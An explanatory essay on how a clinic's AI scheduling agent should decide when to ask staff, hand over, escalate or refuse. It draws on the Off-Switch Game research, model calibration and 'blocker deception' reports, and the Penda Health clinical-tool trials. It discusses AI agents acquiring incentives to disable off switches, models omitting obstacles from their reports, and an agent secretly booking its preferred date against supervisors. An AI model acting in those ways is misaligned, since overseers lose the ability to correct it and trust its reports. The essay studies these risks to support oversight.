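In an invented example, a clinic has 1,000 bookings to make. A wrong booking wastes 60 minutes of staff and patients' time. Asking the receptionist takes three minutes of her time, and 1% of the bookings the agent asks about are still wrong after she answers. The agent should therefore ask whenever its chance of error is above 6% (0.01 + 3 ÷ 60), but it estimates its error rates at a fifth of their true level.

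| Patient | Bookings | True error rate | Agent's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives in town | 800 | 1% | 0.2% |
| Has a long journey | 150 | 20% | 4% |
| Needs someone to accompany them | 50 | 40% | 8% |

| Policy | Questions | Wrong bookings | Total cost in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0 | 58 | 3,480 |
| Always ask | 1,000 | 10 | 3,600 |
| Ask above 6%, using true error rates | 200 | 10 | 1,200 |
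| Ask above 6%, using the agent's estimates | 50 | 38.5 | 2,460 |

The overconfident agent applies the right rule to the wrong risk estimates. It never asks about long journeys because it estimates the risk there at only 4%. Its estimates imply about eight wrong bookings, but it makes 38 or 39, and the total cost is twice what it should be.

If the agent underestimated every error rate by a factor of five, the clinic could compensate by lowering the threshold from 6% to 1.2%. To learn the factor, staff would have to check a random sample of the bookings the agent made without asking. The factor may also vary between bookings, because an agent with no note about the bus has no more reason to rate a booking for a distant village as risky than one for the next street.

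An agent can take up less of the receptionist's time by saving up its questions and asking them together. If two of the three minutes per question go on finding her place again in her work, ten questions asked together take 1.2 minutes each, and asking is worthwhile at any risk above 3%. Waiting works for questions about next month's appointments, but not when the patient is on the phone. At Duke, nurses who waited for more results before calling a doctor lost some of the warning time that the sepsis model had given them.

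Handing over makes sense when no single answer would settle the matter. If a patient calls to say that a dark curtain has come down over one eye, the retina may be detaching, and a nurse needs to question the patient directly. The patient could lose sight in that eye, which matters far more than the nurse's time, so the agent should pass on the call whenever the nurse is more likely to get it right.

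### Why an uncertain agent has reason to accept correction

The rule above is something a clinic can impose on an agent. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked whether an agent that aims to benefit a person would have its own reason to let her stop it. In their model, a robot is considering an action whose value to the person, U, it does not know for certain. It can act at once and bypass her, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and wait. If it waits, she can let it go ahead or switch it off. The robot's incentive to wait is:

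Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

π(U) is the chance that she allows an action worth U. The first term is the expected result of waiting, and the second is the better of acting at once and switching off.

Suppose there is an 80% chance that the robot's action is worth 10 to her and a 20% chance that it does harm worth −30. If the robot acts at once, the average result is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2. If it waits, and she knows which case it is and chooses well, the average is 0.8 × 10 = 8, because she stops the harmful action. The incentive to wait is therefore 6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to a standard theorem that free information cannot have a negative expected value for a rational decision-maker. The model assumes that asking places no burden on her attention. If it does, the robot should ask only when that burden amounts to less than 6, which is the same rule as the clinic's.

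The argument weakens if the person makes mistakes. If she chooses wrongly 10% of the time, waiting is still worth 6.6, but once she is wrong more than 43% of the time, the robot does better to act at once. The paper gives the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where the car should not let the child switch it off.

Overconfidence makes this much worse. Suppose the robot wrongly estimates the chance of harm at only 2%. It will then act at once unless the person errs less than about 6% of the time, and few human reviewers are that accurate. With the person who errs 10% of the time, it acts at once and gets 2 on average instead of 6.6.

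When the robot's belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the incentive becomes:

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(C)

π′(U) is how steeply her approval rises as the action gets better, and C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. Uncertainty strengthens the incentive if her decisions track the action's value. The second term is what her interventions would cost if they were as random as lightning. Making the robot as unsure as possible is no solution, because it would then be of little use to her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that its value was highest when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and that excess uncertainty did more damage when the robot had more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes this as a fine balance.

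In the original game, the person knows everything relevant to her choice. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops this assumption and finds that an agent then has new incentives to disable its off switch. This version is closer to most workplaces. The receptionist knows about the bus, while the agent may have just read an email saying that the camera is broken until noon. If she rejects a change of time, the agent may calculate that she would have agreed if she had seen the email. The clinic can reduce this problem by requiring the agent to include what it knows in its question, such as "The camera is broken until noon. Can I move her to one o'clock?"

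These results apply to an idealised agent that solves a game by working out what is best for a person and doing it. Developers do not build language models this way, so whether an actual agent asks for help or accepts correction has to be tested.

### Whether current models know what they do not know

The firm Artificial Analysis tests how often models guess when they do not know the answer to a factual question. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, both released in November 2026. If the test did not change in between, the rate fell sharply and then rose slightly.

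The 59% rate is the share of questions the model guessed on, out of those it did not answer correctly. If a model with this rate answered 600 of 1,000 questions correctly, it would give 236 wrong answers and decline 164 questions. About 28% of its 836 answers would then be wrong, and a user could not tell which. GPT-6.2 Astra has the second-highest accuracy on the same test, so a model can answer many questions correctly and still be bad at declining the ones it can't answer. The test used general questions, and questions about local practice are probably harder because the model's training data may contain nothing about it.

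An agent should also say when something has stopped it from doing its job properly. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that in two tests the new models failed more often than GPT-6 Astra to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this problem under the name "blocker deception". If the clinic's agent made a booking without being able to open the transport notes, the booking would look like any other. The clinic's software should therefore log failed attempts to open a file, so that staff don't depend on the agent to report them.

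There is less evidence about clarifying questions. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra fills in routine gaps from context and asks when the answer could change the outcome, which is roughly what the value-of-asking rule requires. In Codex, it can send a question and continue with work that doesn't depend on the reply. This is a company's description of its own product, not a measurement. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that the newer model solves very hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted, and that most of the feedback on it has been negative. This is one commentator's impression, but it is a reason not to assume that a more capable model will ask better questions.

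A clinic can test whether an agent asks questions when it should by taking 200 past bookings, removing the fact that decided the time from half of them, and giving all 200 to the agent. Sensitivity is the share of these gaps that the agent asks about. Positive predictive value is the share of its questions that concern a real gap, and the receptionist will care about this measure more.

### A tool that interrupts only for serious concerns

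Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, has studied in unusual detail when software should interrupt a clinician. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship. While an officer writes up a visit, a tool called AI Consult uses the language model GPT-4o to check the notes for mistakes. A green tick means no concerns. A yellow bell means moderate concerns, which the officer can open or ignore. A red pop-up means a possible danger to the patient, and the officer has to acknowledge it before continuing but can leave the decision unchanged.

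In an earlier version, officers had to press a button to get advice, and they did so in only about 60% of visits. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) describes how Penda arrived at the new design. Penda first planned to have the tool check the notes when a patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory. By then the officer had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to change, so the tool now runs each time the officer leaves an important field in the notes. Early versions raised red alerts when parts of the patient's history were missing. It was reasonable to ask for this information, but collecting it would have changed how officers worked too drastically, so Penda relaxed the threshold. It added the green tick because officers had been waiting to see whether an alert would appear.

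Penda then randomly gave the tool to about half of the officers at each of 15 clinics. The study covered nearly 40,000 visits in early 2025, and 108 physicians who did not know about the tool rated the notes from 5,666 of them. During the first month, an induction period with training but little encouragement, officers with the tool left a red alert unresolved almost as often as those without it. The software recorded alerts for officers without the tool but did not show them. Penda then appointed respected colleagues as champions, coached individuals, and told officers how they ranked on unresolved red alerts. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell from 35–40% to 20% among officers with the tool, and stayed at about 40% among the others.

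| Type of error | Reduction in first month | Reduction after active rollout |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 16.7% | 31.8% |
| Tests ordered | 13.8% | 10.3% |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% | 16.0% |
| Treatment | 4.3% | 12.7% |

After the rollout, the tool prevented about one treatment error in every 14 visits. Coaching may not explain all of the improvement, because during the first month Penda also watched officers at work, found that the tool was too slow, and fixed it. Part of the difference between the two periods could also be chance, since the estimates are imprecise. The reduction in testing errors did not grow.

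The notes are also an imperfect measure of care, since an officer can satisfy the tool by writing more. When two physicians rated the same visit, their agreement on whether it contained an error was only modestly better than chance. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, paid for the study and took part in the analysis. On follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that was not statistically significant.

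In a later and larger test of patients' health, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomised 103 officers at 16 Penda clinics and analysed 9,347 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the data are compatible with anything from 45% lower to 8% higher. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reports the 23% as a decrease in failures, although the unadjusted rate was slightly higher with the tool. Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's authors, says in the article that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

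The trial confirmed that the tool improved the notes, including the diagnoses and treatment plans. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 20% of cases and partly in 57%. The experts thought the officer's decision about whether to follow it was unjustified in 72% of cases. Reviewers cannot see everything an officer saw in the room, so the true figure may be lower, but it would have to be much lower for the officers to look more reliable than the alerts. Unlike the 2025 rollout, the trial added no incentives to use the tool, which may have limited its effect.

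A good interruption can also prompt practitioners to use skills that the software lacks. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, told NPR about a baby who seemed to have a cold. The tool pointed out the baby's fast heart rate and suggested checking the heart. She listened, heard a murmur and referred the child to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. She finds the tool's advice helpful about half the time.

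### From observing to acting alone

AI Consult only gives advice. An agent that makes bookings itself needs limits on what it may do, and a clinic can relax these in stages as evidence accumulates.

| Stage | What the scheduling agent may do | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | Read bookings and notes, and change nothing | Staff approve what it may read |
| Draft | Propose times in a separate file | Staff compare every draft with their own choice |
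| Act with approval | Prepare bookings that take effect once approved | The receptionist approves each one |
| Act alone | Make bookings directly | Staff handle exceptions and check a random sample |

In Weber and Taneja's version, each skill has its own stage, so an agent might book routine check-ups alone while still drafting post-surgery appointments. It moves up a stage only if reviewers correct it less often than they did three review periods earlier, the correction rate is below a set limit, and a named person authorises the change. If the work can be scored reliably, enough of it must also pass. The agent is demoted automatically if corrections rise too far or requests become unlike those it has handled before, and it needs a new authorisation to move back up.

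It makes sense for demotion to be easier than promotion, since an unnecessary demotion only adds some reviewing time. The requirement for improvement makes less sense, because an agent that needed no corrections from the start could never improve on its record and so would never qualify. A clinic could drop this condition and rely on the limit. It should also find out why corrections have risen before it retrains the agent. The agent may have got worse, or the bus timetable or the clinic's own standards may have changed.

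A low correction rate is ambiguous because it depends on the reviewer too:

Correction rate = agent's error rate × share of errors the reviewer catches

If the receptionist corrects 2 of every 100 bookings, the agent's error rate could be 2% if she catches every error, or 10% if she catches only a fifth of them. Planting errors, as Weber and Taneja recommend, can help show which is closer to the truth. If she catches only 4 of 20 planted errors, the agent's error rate is probably nearer 10%, but with so few planted errors it could be anywhere from about 5% to 35%. The planted errors also have to resemble real ones, because an appointment at three in the morning is much easier to spot than one that doesn't fit the bus timetable. The time she takes to approve each booking is easier to measure and can also warn that she is missing errors.

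A good record is weak evidence about rare disasters. If an agent makes n bookings without a serious error, the clinic can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3 ÷ n. Ruling out a rate of one in 1,000 at that confidence takes about 3,000 properly checked bookings with no serious error. For some tasks the clinic should set a highest stage in advance, however good the agent's record. *From Algorithm to Bedside* (Abdelqader, Alkhateeb and colleagues, 2026) would allow AI to draft administrative letters with ordinary professional review, but advises against letting it diagnose, prescribe or sort patients by urgency on its own without formal evidence and oversight.

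### When local practice is wrong

So far the receptionist has usually been right. But suppose the agent finds the clinic booking patients with urgent eye findings six weeks ahead, although the hospital's guideline is two weeks. The agent could follow the clinic's practice, raise the matter with a named person, or refuse to make the booking.

The agent may not know the reason for the practice, which is an argument for following it. A nurse may already phone these patients every week, or the two-week patients may go to another clinic. Departing from the written rule can be good medicine, as when the Chinese oncologists repeated a kidney test before giving a treatment that Watson had not recommended. Staff can also predict what the agent will do if it follows their practice. But if the practice is harmful, the agent will apply it to every patient, whereas an uneasy receptionist might make exceptions.

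Raising the matter combines what the agent has read with what the staff know. It also takes little time per case, because one conversation can affect many cases. Suppose an agent suspects that a booking habit wastes 20 minutes for each of 500 patients a year. If there is a 10% chance that the habit is wrong, and a 50% chance that the manager would correct a wrong habit, a report saves an average of 500 minutes a year (0.1 × 0.5 × 20 × 500). That is far more than the half hour the manager might need to look into it. An agent should therefore question a general practice at a much lower level of suspicion than it would need to question a single booking, but it should do so once, not at every booking.

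The agent still has to do something while it waits for an answer. For the urgent patients, it could book the six-week appointment, so that nobody is left without one, and tell the responsible doctor the same day. The doctor can then bring the appointment forward. If an action cannot be undone, the agent should hand over the case instead.

An agent should refuse an instruction when no fact it might be missing could make the instruction acceptable. For example, a manager might tell it to record that patients declined appointments they were never offered, so that the clinic meets its waiting-time target. The agent should refuse to make the false entry and report the instruction to someone other than that manager. In less clear cases, refusing to make a booking may harm the patient by making them wait even longer. When the agent does refuse, it should leave the decision to a person. If it secretly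 books the date it prefers, it bypasses its supervisors. The off-switch argument supports doing so only when the supervisors are very unreliable, and an overconfident agent is likely to judge their reliability poorly.

In the randomised trial at Penda's clinics, officers prescribed antibiotics to 79% of patients with a temperature of 38°C or more without the tool and 76% with it. Antibiotic treatment, including decisions to withhold it, was correct for fewer than half of these patients in both groups. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that the habit may be too ingrained for the tool to change, or that there were too few such patients to detect a difference. An agent that learned from past prescriptions would have copied the habit, while one that refused to process such prescriptions would have kept antibiotics from some patients who needed them. Since advice to individual officers made little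 difference, the sensible next step would be to report the overall pattern to the clinical director.

Practitioners may also disagree. In the 2025 Penda study, two physicians who rated the same treatment were more than one point apart on a five-point scale in about a third of cases. An agent that keeps asking will often find someone who supports what it already planned to do. It should follow the person responsible for the patient that day and record the disagreement, without seeking a third opinion on its own. The clinic can leave two nurses' different habits alone if both work, but if the results differ, someone with authority over both nurses has to choose.

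Abdelqader and colleagues point out that clinicians are accountable whether they follow or override an AI recommendation, usually without being able to see how the system reached it. The agent's record should therefore show what it asked, what it disclosed and who decided. The named person needs a deputy and a deadline for replying. In Allegheny County, some staff stopped writing reasons for overrides because they seldom got a useful answer. An agent would keep filing reports even if nobody read them, so the clinic should count how many get a reply.
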